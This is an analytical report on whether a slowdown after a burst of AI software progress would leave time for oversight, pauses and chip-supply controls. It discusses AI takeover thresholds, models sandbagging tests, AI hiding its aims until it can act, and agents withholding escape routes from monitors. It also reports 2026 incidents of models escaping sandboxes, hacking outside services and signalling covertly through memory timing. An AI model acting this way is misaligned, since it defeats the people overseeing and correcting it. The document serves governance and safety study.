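Progress also slows when a company pauses training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in 2026, or cannot get enough chips. Suppose a company normally runs 1,000 experiments a month and finds 10 useful improvements. If a pause or shortage halves the number of experiments, it might find five. If ideas are running out, it might also find only five, but from all 1,000 experiments. Monthly progress is the same in both cases, but the yield per experiment is twice as high in the first.

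The comparison is imperfect because a company with fewer chips would try its most promising ideas first, so its yield might rise even as ideas became scarcer. Outsiders who know only the release dates and scores of new models cannot make the comparison.

Spending patterns can also cause a false signal. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January 2026 update, attributes some of the recent speed to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable part of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year, the same rate as in the post, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November. If the slowdown came during a burst, people could mistake it for progress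 from software running out.

#### A burst that nobody outside sees

A company can keep its best models for internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR estimated a greater acceleration than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's earlier report on Haiku 5.5 because METR included data from new unreleased models.

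Unreleased models could hide a slowdown as well as a burst of progress. Suppose a company makes a year's worth of progress each month but releases only part of it. When its research slows, it can keep releasing better models that it had held back, so progress looks steady to customers for months after the slowdown begins.

If the company released nothing until it needed more hardware, the construction boom would be the first public sign. Outsiders would get only one warning and would probably misjudge it. They might take the boom for the start of the explosion and expect several years of gradual growth in AI's abilities, when the largest jump had already happened.

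#### AI that hides what it can do

An AI system that deliberately did badly on tests could make progress appear to stop. METR checked GPT-5 for this behaviour and concluded that it was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR based this conclusion partly on an automated review of the model's reasoning, which also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

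Such checks would be harder after full automation, because AI would run most of the experiments and keep the records that people use to judge it. Human staff could still retrain an old model with the newest methods and measure for themselves how much computing it took. That would show how good the company's current software was, but not whether an AI had found something better and withheld it. So people could believe software had reached its limits while the AI still had large improvements available.

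### What companies have to disclose

Existing laws would not give governments the data they need. Chan and colleagues examined reporting rules including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that the rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report.

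They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors on AI's share of research contributions and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would improve estimates of r. Although the proposal aims to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, the same figures would show a slowdown if companies kept reporting them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also gives companies, governments and nonprofits roles in collecting such data, and recommends starting with the most neglected measures.

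Companies have reasons to keep the data private. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of details from METR's report, saying they were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The removals also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

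Evidence of a slowdown would also be sensitive. Rivals would learn from it which research directions had stopped producing results, and investors could worry. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so bad news about its progress could now lower its share price.

Confidential reporting would avoid part of this conflict, because a regulator could see the figures without publishing them. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and compare them to the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anthropic has already committed to embedded evaluators, separately from METR's study. Such evaluators would be most useful if they could see research results as they arrived and report to someone with the power to act. With yearly reports, a government might learn of the slowdown only 12 months into a 24-month window, and the second report, needed to confirm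 it, would arrive as the window closed.

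## Judging what the AI can already do by then

A government could recognise the slowdown early and still be unable to do much about it. AI systems keep their abilities when progress slows, so a burst of software gains might end with AI strong enough to defeat any new restriction. People would then have no good way to use the warning, however many months the gap lasted. How serious this objection is depends on how software gains affect AI's abilities and how much AI would still need from people by then.

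### From software gains to abilities

Forethought measures a burst in effective compute, which is hard to picture as a change in what AI can do, so Davidson and Houlden describe a company whose software improves a millionfold (six OOMs). At the start it runs 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. At the end it runs 30 million superhuman AI researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each exceeds the best human expert in ability by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one.

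The starting point is slightly too high under Forethought's definition of full automation. If a company replaced each of its 1,000 researchers with 30 AIs as capable as that researcher, the 30,000 AIs would on average be as good as its average researcher, not its best.

The conversion comes from *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay by Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute brings three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold better rank within a profession. An engineer who rose from 1,000th best in the world to 50th would have improved 20-fold. For AI that already beats everyone, the same improvement is like picking the best engineer from 20 Earths instead of one. Six tenfold gains improve the rank by about eight OOMs. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee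 at a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world, three OOMs below the best. Eight OOMs is about 2.7 times that gap, which they round to three times.

Greenblatt prefers to measure ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people in a profession differ, because he thinks ranks understate progress beyond the human range. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th. Someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than everyone else. He estimates that each tenfold software gain adds about 1.2 standard deviations. He assumes that when AI fully automates AI research, it is between half and one standard deviation below the best people. The table applies his figures to Davidson and Houlden's 30,000 AIs.

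| Software gain | Number of AIs | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent human workers | Ability compared with the best people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 30 times | 900,000 | 0.5 to 1 standard deviation below |
| 3 OOMs | 810,000 | 59 times | 47 million | About 3 above |
| 4 OOMs | 2.4 million | 73 times | 180 million | About 4 above |
| 6 OOMs | 22 million | 114 times | 2.5 billion | About 6 above |

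The last row differs from the original illustration only because Greenblatt rounds the result of six steps to 1,000 times as many copies and four times the speed, and Davidson and Houlden use his rounded figures.

Greenblatt thinks people probably could not control AI like that in the last row with ordinary safeguards. He thinks developers might just barely control AI that was only four standard deviations above the best people, if they strictly limited its speed and numbers and had humans do a great deal of auditing. He converts that level to about four OOMs.

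In two runs of Forethought's model at its median values, software gains four OOMs by about month 6 in the shorter run and month 10 in the longer one. Progress peaks in month 3 or 5 respectively, when the gain is only 1.8 OOMs, but the slowdown would be hard to recognise at first. Doublings start to take three weeks, long enough to rule out chance, only around month 9 or 14, after gains of 5.5 or 4.8 OOMs. (These doublings are smaller than doublings of effective compute, and four of them make one OOM in the shorter run and eight in the longer.) On these figures, a company would become sure of the slowdown after its AI had passed the level at which control might barely be possible.

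These dates could easily be wrong, because the evidence for 1.2 standard deviations per OOM is thin. It comes mainly from exams on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation, after a gain of perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs in effective compute. GPT-4's lead was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate study. Greenblatt also gets 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM from the link between brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, the latter partly by judging a graph by eye. At half a standard deviation per OOM, AI would need 9 or 10 OOMs, close to Forethought's median ceiling for software, to reach the level at which control might barely be possible. At three per OOM, it would need only about 1.6 and would get there before the burst peaked.

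How far a burst could go is just as uncertain. In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, a critic asked why a learning algorithm better than the brain's should give a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this part of the estimate was "especially ungrounded". He also accepted that a wider range would be fair and would make very large bursts more likely.

### The level at which AI could take over

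Greenblatt and Mallen call AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI. A takeover means that the AI and any partners gain effective control of most resources. The AI could act alone, help its developers seize power, or work with a country hostile to the United States. The probability is what Greenblatt and Mallen would estimate if they knew what the US government knew at the time. They chose 25% to mark the point at which states should be very worried about their sovereignty.

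Their definition of takeover-capable AI excludes takeovers that could be prevented by plausible action on visible human institutions. For example, a company building stronger AI for a takeover years later does not yet have takeover-capable AI, because a government could still step in. The definition includes AI that escapes and builds a more powerful successor under its control, or that secretly gains control of how a company trains later models. Sabotaging safety research would not be enough by itself.

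A commenter pointed out that this definition depends heavily on the assumption of a monopoly. If an AI company or a rival state knew that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it would have a huge advantage over the rest of the world. Perhaps today's AI would already give it a 25% chance of taking over, once it had used that AI to build something better.

The commenter suggested asking instead how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose AI developers gain the ability to judge which models are too dangerous to deploy, but gain it six months from now instead of today. If that delay would, say, double the risk of an AI-assisted takeover, then by this test uncontrolled AI is already catastrophically dangerous. The commenter proposed a similar test for the theft of a model. The reply conceded that the post's definition was problematic but called these alternatives even harder to reason about.

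They later offered an amended definition that suits the second window better. AI is takeover-capable once no plausible intervention on human-controlled institutions within a few months could still prevent a plausible takeover. Either the AI can take over by itself, or a group of people can use it to seize power almost immediately and then resist any intervention. Showing the world how dangerous the situation is would then help much less. By this definition, AI can pass the threshold partway through a two-year window, and the months left in the window would then be of little use for preventing a takeover.

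If AI that dominates top human experts arrives before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen estimate a 75% chance that developers could build it without massive compute automation. They put the chance that developers actually build it this way at about 60%. If both figures rest on the same condition, developers who could avoid the hardware expansion would do so about 80% of the time. They would avoid it because increasing chip production more than tenfold above trend is slow and difficult.

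The 60% covers more than the cases in which a second window would come too late. In some cases, AI becomes takeover-capable during the burst, before any slowdown, and these support the objection. In others, software slows first and AI crosses the threshold months later, while the new fabs are still under construction, so people would have had some useful time. In still others, there is no software explosion at all. Greenblatt gives only about 50% to a self-accelerating explosion that goes more than 500-fold beyond the trend, so a good part of the 75% must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a single large speed-up, a new kind of algorithm, or a developer buying up existing chips.

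#### Have chips and algorithms always advanced together?

Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, raised the earlier objection to the 60% estimate in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*. He argues that AI progress has always come from scaling up chips, algorithms and spending together, and that hardware has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, so past rates of AI progress already include the effect of that delay.

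Greenblatt replied that this was wrong about where the chips came from. AI companies had multiplied their hardware spending by 3 to 4 each year, while chip production had grown far more slowly. The companies had got their chips by taking a rising share of TSMC's output. If the trend continued, AI would need more than TSMC's entire output by 2027. He thought developers had until about 2030 to build takeover-capable AI before one of these trends broke. After that, either their spending would have to grow more slowly or chip production would have to rise well above its old path.

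Later figures support him on chip supply, since high-performance computing now makes up most of TSMC's sales and newly sold AI computing power is growing more slowly than in 2023. But as Marks answered, a chip shortage only shows that AI progress should slow down, not that AI will be able to take over before chipmakers have had time to expand.

The disagreement is then about whether AI would earn enough to pay for the new fabs long before it could take over. Greenblatt doubts it would, because he thinks a tenfold expansion of fabs would require AI to create well over $1 trillion of economic value a year. TSMC's yearly revenue was only about $100 billion when he and Mallen wrote, so ten times as much would be about $1 trillion. If AI spreads widely through ordinary business while it is still fairly weak, it could earn that much and pay for the fabs first. If its most valuable work is improving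 AI inside one company, the earnings may come too late. A software explosion fits the second case, so Greenblatt's position is more convincing there than for AI progress in general.

#### How soon after automation?

Around the start of 2025, Greenblatt guessed that an immediate AI takeover would become very plausible, without countermeasures, a median of two years after AI made research staff as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. If full automation came halfway through those two years, takeover would become very plausible about 12 months after full automation, which is also when software progress slows in the short burst used earlier to estimate the window.

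The two years may be close to starting. In Forethought's equations, researchers who think ten times as fast make software progress 3.2 times as fast. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress roughly doubles, which matches METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026. The match is weak evidence because that estimate was very uncertain. Greenblatt also told 80,000 Hours that once AI could do week-long tasks, it might, with some extra work, come close to automating a research engineer's job. Leading models can now finish tasks of that length in METR's tests, though these tasks have clearer right answers than much real research.

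### Abilities that need no new factories

An AI that wanted power could use several abilities long before anyone built robots for it.

Cyber operations need only computers, and the targets are already online. A successful attack can also give the attacker more computing power. In 2026, AI agents from leading developers broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests, and in one case hundreds of agents took part. They did not come close to taking over a country, but they needed only hardware that was already running. Defenders can use AI too, so the outcome of an attack would depend partly on whether they received equally good systems in time.

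To persuade people, an AI has to reach them, and AI companies already give it access to hundreds of millions of users. Influencing a few officials or executives who rely on AI for advice may matter more. Designing weapons is also mostly thinking, but somebody still has to make them. Existing laboratories and workshops might be enough to make a few, but equipping an army would require large factories.

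Influence over the developer could matter most, because the AI would already be writing the company's research code, running its experiments and explaining the results to managers. It could pass its own aims on to much stronger AI by changing how the company trained later models, and unlike an outside attacker, it would not have to break in first.

### What AI would still need from people

People would still have to do the physical work that keeps an AI running. Chips and cooling systems fail, power stations need fuel and repairs, and replacements come from supply chains that employ people on several continents. An AI that lost these workers' cooperation could keep operating for a while, but its computing power would shrink as equipment broke down. Robots could not replace the workers quickly, because even if production surged, it would take years to build enough robots for mines, power stations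 and fabs.

An AI's need for human workers protects people much less if the AI wants to rule them than if it wants to do without them, since dictators depend on workers too. The AI could pay people, mislead them about who they were working for, or give orders through an official who obeyed it. Because Greenblatt and Mallen count takeovers with human partners, an AI could be takeover-capable while it still needed millions of people to keep the electricity on.

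AI might also stop depending on human labour sooner than robot production suggests. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that after a millionfold gain, his AIs would have about a 50% chance of making, within a year, technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atom-by-atom manufacturing. AI with such methods might soon stop needing human workers or ordinary fabs, and could also end the hardware delay that creates the window.

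#### A limited number of copies

Existing chips limit how many copies of an AI can work at once. Greenblatt roughly estimates that the first expert-level AIs might need so much computing that a company could run only the equivalent of 20,000 human experts. He assumed that the company would have $15 million worth of computing an hour and that a human expert costs $300 an hour, so the same money would pay for 50,000 experts. He divided by ten because the AI might cost ten times as much as a person for the same work, and multiplied by four because it never stops working.

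In his later essay he guessed that a company could run the equivalent of a million researchers, 50 times the earlier figure of 20,000. A burst of software progress could close this gap quickly. According to the conversion in the table, a thousandfold software gain multiplies the number of AIs by 27 and almost doubles their speed, which turns 20,000 human equivalents into about a million.

A shortage of chips could still decide whether a takeover succeeds. Greenblatt and Mallen note that an AI might be able to take over with enough copies, yet not count as takeover-capable because it lacks the chips to run them. An escaped copy would be more limited still, since it would have to rent or steal computing power without being noticed. But the world's stock of chips would keep growing during the window. If computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, an AI that could at first run only a seventh of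 the copies it needed could run almost all of them after two years.

#### Experience of the world

Some abilities may need practice that computers cannot provide. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* argues that current methods of building AI allow unlimited progress only on tasks whose results are easy to check. AI research has many such tasks, so AI might become superhuman at improving models in the ways people improve them now, while gaining little skill at politics or long-term planning. If so, even a very large burst of software progress would not produce AI that could take over.

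The opposite expectation is that superintelligence in every field will follow soon after AI automates AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes this as almost the default story of AI progress. He points out that companies that once pursued general intelligence now concentrate on coding and AI research. METR's tests give the narrower view some support, since models did much better on long tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended work.

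But an AI doesn't need every ability to be dangerous. Greenblatt expects AI to be far better than people at some tasks by the time it matches experts overall, and a system with several ways of reaching its goal can avoid the ones it is bad at. An AI can practise breaking into computers because success is clear, which isn't true of winning a government's trust over several years. If Ruthenis is right, the AI at the end of a burst would be much better at attacking computer networks and influencing its successors than at running a country. It could do great damage without being able to take over, and people would still have a real chance to respond.

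### Whose aims the AI serves

Greenblatt and Mallen's threshold concerns what AI could do if it or its users tried, but the implications of strong AI for the window depend on whether anyone is trying.

If the AI shares its overseers' aims, its strength is mostly an advantage, because it can warn them about dangers and help them use the time. In a 24-month window after a thousandfold gain, an AI thinking 59 times as fast as a person could do 117 years' worth of thinking. The objection that the slowdown came too late would then be weak. But the overseers would need good evidence that the AI shared their aims, and an AI hiding other aims would try to give them the same evidence.

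An AI with hidden aims might have good reason to behave well during the window. As long as it needed human workers, it would gain by waiting for the robots and chips that people were building for it. Two years without incident would then be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. But waiting would also be risky, because people might discover its aims or replace it with a model trained differently. An AI that expected this could act early, even with poor odds. A government that announced new restrictions might therefore trigger the attempt it wanted to prevent. The government would have the best chance of surviving that attempt if the AI was still fairly weak.

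The exact level of ability matters a great deal in this case. Greenblatt thinks a careful company might be able to use AI somewhat weaker than he expects at the end of the first year without a huge security failure, if it accepted a large slowdown. One such failure would be AI secretly using a large share of the company's chips with enough access to tamper with the company's systems directly. For a company that goes as fast as possible and makes little effort to control its AI, he puts the chance of avoiding such failures at perhaps 10% to 20%. These judgements assume that the company has no trustworthy AI much better than the best systems of 2025 to help watch the new ones. With that help, it could safely use somewhat stronger AI.

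The third possibility is that the AI does as it is told, but only a few people give the instructions. Checks for hidden aims would find nothing, since the danger would come from those instructions. Leaders who seize power usually need many others to cooperate, and some may refuse. A company that had replaced its researchers with obedient AI would have fewer employees who could refuse an order or warn the public. The need for human labour would also be less of an obstacle, because the leaders might already have money, legal authority and loyal staff.

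Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, whereas growth that includes chips and factories would spread it across many countries and industries. A small group with obedient AI would therefore have its greatest advantage over everyone else around the end of the software explosion. Once it needed more hardware, it would have to bargain with chipmakers, power companies and foreign governments, who could attach conditions, so it would have a reason to seize power before ordering any. The slowdown would benefit outsiders mainly by forcing the group to ask for their help, but only if the group did not already have enough AI to take what it wanted.

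### Large bursts and short windows

In general, the more software improves before it slows, the stronger the AI is and the less time remains before new chips arrive. The time is shorter because stronger AI can plan chip factories better and help build them faster. A small burst of software progress should leave weaker AI and more time, both of which make it safer than a large burst when the AI may have hidden aims.

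But AI would keep improving during the window, so its length in months overstates the time people have to act. If software returns to its pace before full automation, about half an OOM a year, and computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, effective compute grows by about 0.9 OOMs a year. In the next table, the window stays at 24 months, and control becomes barely possible at four OOMs above full automation.

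| Software gain in the burst | Time until AI reaches four OOMs | Usable part of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 26 months | All 24 months |
| 3 OOMs | 13 months | 13 months |
| 3.5 OOMs | 7 months | 7 months |
| 4 OOMs or more | None | None |

After a thousandfold burst, people would have 13 useful months. If outsiders needed nine of them to be confident that hardware had taken over from software, as in the earlier example, four would remain. With a burst only three times as large, almost half of the 13 months would be gone before the slowdown began. The threshold depends on Greenblatt's uncertain conversion, so the exact figures matter less than how fast the useful time shrinks as the burst grows.

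If the AI shares its overseers' aims, a larger burst is not clearly worse. By the conversion in the first table, the AIs could do about 95 million person-years of work in a 24-month window after a thousandfold gain, and 630 million in a three-month window after a millionfold gain. But a single line of thought could advance by only 29 years in the shorter window, compared with 117 in the longer one, and people would have three months instead of 24 to understand the results and agree on what to do.

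A large burst can still leave a long window, because AI can become much smarter without making concrete set faster or wafers pass through a fab in a day. In the shorter run of Forethought's model, software gains six OOMs by month 10. If the time needed to build a fab fell steadily from 36 months to 12 during the burst, the first AI-driven fabs would open in month 22. The company would have a full year with AI far above human level and no large new supply of chips. That year would be extremely valuable if people could trust the AI, but otherwise it would give the AI another year to act.

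After a small burst of software progress, the AI would still be fairly weak, but people could have little time to prepare before it improved again. If chipmakers had already finished several fabs or had produced too much memory, a developer could buy more hardware as soon as software progress slowed.

The size of the burst also doesn't show how capable the AI was when the burst started. Companies may need years to automate the last parts of AI research, such as choosing which problems to study. By then, their AI might already be far better than people at programming, hacking and persuasion. Earlier systems would also have found many of the easy software improvements, so the final burst would be small. Even with a small burst and a long window, the AI could have been too strong before either began.

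## Deciding what the pause could be used for, and by whom

The owners of the chips and algorithms control a burst of AI progress from software, but once it ends they have to bargain with others for new hardware. How people could use the slowdown therefore depends on who has joined the bargaining by then and what they have prepared.

### From one company to many countries

Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most probably happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips and leading developers. Developing better chips would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the main US allies in the semiconductor supply chain. Their power would be indirect. TSMC, for example, can refuse to make chips for a company that trains frontier models. When progress also requires more mines, power stations and factories, countries that can quickly expand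 their industry gain influence. Davidson and colleagues name China and the Gulf states, which combine a strong industrial base with permissive regulation.

A chipmaker would have the most influence early in the second window, when the developer had run short of software gains but was still waiting for its new hardware. Countries that build quickly would gain most of their influence later, as the window closed.

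Davidson and colleagues also suggest that authoritarian states may have an advantage over democracies in the industrial phase. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such states could lose the race to human-level AI but still win the race to industrial dominance. *Regimes and industrialization*, which compares most of the world's countries over 200 years, gives the idea some historical support. It concludes that autocracies may have a significant advantage in building heavy industry because autocrats depend on different social groups, face different security threats and have different policy tools.

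Holding down consumption might be one such tool. In Binder's model, an automated economy doubles about every 14 months if it reinvests nearly everything, and every 26 months if people consume part of the output. After three years, the first economy would be 5.9 times its original size and the second 2.6 times. But democracies have also cut consumption in wartime, and the historical evidence comes from industries that needed human workers. Advanced chips may be a bigger obstacle for China, because the EUV machines used to make them come from a single Dutch company. China's advantage would be greatest if robots and steelworks could multiply without many leading-edge chips.

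These differences would affect the kind of pause each country wanted. An American government might want to stop and test its AI while it led in software, but fear that China would use the time to build factories. A Chinese government might welcome time to catch up in software but resist any limit on construction.

### Five uses for the time

The times in the table are rough judgements from how long training runs, equipment orders and negotiations take.

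| Use | What must exist beforehand | Time to take effect | If the AI hides its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and correcting the AI | Good tests, secure research systems, evaluators with access | Weeks for tests, about three months per retraining | Tests of behaviour lose much of their value |
| Conditions on chip supply | Legal powers and an agreement among suppliers | Weeks with these in place, a year or more without | Still works, unless the AI already has enough chips |
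| Limits on data-centre power | An agreed threshold and a list of sites | Days or weeks in one country, years by treaty | Slows growth but leaves existing copies running |
| International verification | Inspectors, chip records and rules of access | Years | Still works for hardware, but not for secret research |
| Trusted AI as an overseer | Evidence that it is trustworthy, and officials trained to use it | Days to months | Could make things worse |

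#### Testing and correcting the AI

During a burst, a better model may replace the one evaluators are studying before they finish. After the slowdown, they could examine one model for months. If each attempt to correct it took three months of retraining and three of testing, a 24-month window would allow four attempts in sequence. More chips would allow more attempts at once, but researchers could not use the results of one attempt to design another running at the same time.

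OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews the company already requires, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolated computers because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment (whether the model shares its developers' aims) to prevent harm. It also monitors the model's actions and reasoning, which makes cheating easier to catch when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

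An AI with hidden aims would have good reason to leave it out. The developer would then have to rely more on isolation and on research into methods that don't depend on the AI being honest. That research may take most of the window, even if the tests and secure computers it requires are ready on the first day.

#### Conditions on chip supply

Before delivering chips or machines, suppliers could require safety tests, outside inspectors or limits on use. They lose most of this influence on delivery, because the buyer can then run the hardware without their consent. An EUV machine takes more than a year to arrive, so a government with licensing powers could still attach conditions to existing orders when the pause began. A government without such powers would have to pass a law while its most important exporter was under pressure to deliver.

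The supplier countries would also need to agree on what to ask for. If the Netherlands wanted inspectors and South Korea wanted cheap access to the AI, the developer could offer each a separate deal. Some governments might use the opportunity for commercial gain and ask for no safety measures.

Withholding hardware does not depend on the AI being honest, which makes it one of the better options if people suspect the AI has hidden aims. But it can't restrain an AI that could take over using existing chips. Inspectors would also have to judge whether the AI was safe enough for deliveries to resume, and hidden aims would make that judgement very hard.

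#### A limit in gigawatts

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on his blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. Other countries could join and might be allowed to build more to serve their own people.

Wenger expects even a crude limit to cause a significant delay, because he thinks AI can't improve itself without massive amounts of additional computing capacity. If a software explosion can run on existing chips, the limit would not prevent it, but it could lengthen the pause afterwards, when the developer needs more hardware.

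Better chips would weaken the limit. If computing per watt doubled every two years, a country that added no power could still double its computing capacity during a 24-month window by replacing old chips. That is much less than the 6.8-fold increase it would get at the recent growth rate, but AI might improve chips far more quickly.

The size threshold also matters. Wenger would have countries declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, but that rule would have covered none of those operating in September 2026, because the largest, Colossus 2, fell just short. Companies could also build several sites just below the threshold to avoid declaring them. Texas used a threshold of 75 megawatts when it paused grid approvals in 2026, which would cover many more sites but give inspectors more work.

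#### International verification

Wenger would check the limit by copying the system that verifies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries declare their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit regularly and can demand access at short notice. The agency also tracks fissile material using accounts, seals and cameras. For AI, countries would declare large data centres and account for processors and memory, and a new body would inspect the sites.

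Wenger thinks some of this would be easier than for nuclear weapons. Gigawatt data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, and advanced chips pass through only a few suppliers. This argument is strong when applied to new chips and large sites. But the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model, so counting them does not show how they are being used. Rival governments could verify a halt in construction much more easily than a halt in software research.

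A chip register would also need to start early, because inspectors would have trouble tracing chips bought years before. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and the register included every new chip, a register started one year before the window opened would cover 62% of that capacity at the opening. One started two years before would cover 85%.

An AI's hidden aims would not make a physical count wrong. But an AI good at hacking might alter digital records, so inspectors would need seals and site visits as well as databases.

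#### Trusted AI as an overseer

AI might shorten the negotiations, which are among the slowest steps in the table. Forethought describes AI delegates that could share their governments' secrets with each other, work out a deal and then forget everything except its terms. Other AI systems could enforce a treaty, or build a record of accurate forecasts that both sides have reason to trust.

Governments might not be ready to use such help. Procurement rules and privacy concerns could keep the best AI out of government offices when it matters most, and officials might follow only the advice they already agreed with. Governments would need secure systems and some experience using them before the burst.

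Companies already use AI to oversee AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. In 2026, it used teams of its own agents to look for ways to escape its research systems. If those agents had hidden aims, they could report minor flaws and keep the best escape route to themselves. Staff could plant known flaws to see whether the agents reported them, but an agent that recognised the test would pass. An older and weaker model might be easier to trust, but it could miss what a much stronger AI was doing.

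### What would push against a pause

Forethought expects huge incentives to keep going rather than pause. Cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and give everyone a standard of living that only the richest people have now. If a pause delayed these benefits by two years, some people would suffer or die as a result. Most of the benefits depend on robots and factories, so halting their construction would deprive the public of much more than halting frontier training runs would.

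Growth could bring some safety. Forethought notes that richer societies tend to spend more on reducing risks and are less likely to go to war. But these effects would probably take years, whereas fast industrial growth would soon give AI more physical infrastructure to control. Many routes to an AI takeover depend on such infrastructure, so the argument that growth brings safety is weak unless people already have good reason to trust the AI.

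Military rivalry is harder to set aside. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how accelerating growth could let a single country produce more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson and MacAskill's podcast discusses a less extreme case, in which an economy twice the size of its rival's might gain a 30-year lead in technology. A government that took such forecasts seriously could fear that a pause would risk permanent defeat. It would probably agree to pause only if it could verify that its rivals had paused too.

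Wenger thinks AI companies would benefit from a joint slowdown because it could save them all money. Spending on new capacity keeps growing, although customers have not yet absorbed what current models can do. A company that slowed down alone would lose its position. Wenger accepts that share prices would probably fall in a joint slowdown.

His argument concerns today's AI, which companies are slow to adopt. After a large burst of software progress, AI might be so productive that the first company to get more chips would earn enormous profits. Companies would still find it easy to stop software training, because it would be producing little further improvement. They would be much less willing to delay hardware, and by then a hardware pause would matter more than a software one.

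### Would a pause store up a later jump?

Some people argue that a pause makes later progress more dangerous. If chips accumulate while nobody trains better AI, whoever makes the next advance can immediately use a large stock of spare computing power, known as a hardware overhang. On this view, developers should keep building the most capable AI that the available hardware allows, so that its abilities grow gradually and people have time to adapt.

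*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument. It points out that intelligence may have thresholds. Our ancestors' intelligence grew gradually over generations, but humans still changed the world too quickly for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover methods that soon let a thousand better AIs run on the same hardware. Even without a pause, a developer would have spare chips as soon as a large training run ended, and could use them to run many copies of the new model.

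The main objection is that racing does not teach anyone how to build AI that cares about what its designers want. The page also calls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, inconsistent because he used the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware. That may be a reason to doubt his motives, but it doesn't show that an overhang is harmless.

The danger depends on how long the pause lasts and what continues during it. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would grow by about 3% in 11 days and 6.8-fold in two years. The two-year increase is 0.8 orders of magnitude, far less than the three of a small software explosion, but it could still matter if AI was already close to being able to take over. A limit on new chips or data centres would make this increase smaller.

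But ideas could accumulate instead. If governments stopped construction while AI continued to design fabs and robots, companies could build much faster when the ban ended. Suppose a fab takes 36 months to build today, and two years of design work cut this to 12. A company that started today would finish in month 36, and so would one that waited out a 24-month ban. The ban would not delay the first new fabs, and later fabs would go up three times as fast as today's. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict the design work as well, and compliance would be much harder to verify than with a construction ban.

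### How people acted on warnings in 2026

Companies and governments received several warnings in 2026, and some paused. The table shows how long each pause lasted and what ended it.

| Pause | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release, summer | 2 weeks | OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring |
| OpenAI's frontier training, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | OpenAI fixed the flaws its agents had found |
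| Texas environmental permits, 21 September to 16 November | 8 weeks | The governor's office said the grid operator had collected its data |
| Texas grid approvals, from 3 August | Nearly 4 months by 28 November | Apparently still in force on that date |

#### The companies

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. The large run was still on hold in late August.

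Less than a month later, a model found a gap in the system that was supposed to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped frontier training and had its agents attack the research systems, as ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes. The agents found unknown software flaws, ways out of isolated machines, and a way to signal each other through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November, OpenAI said it was also holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

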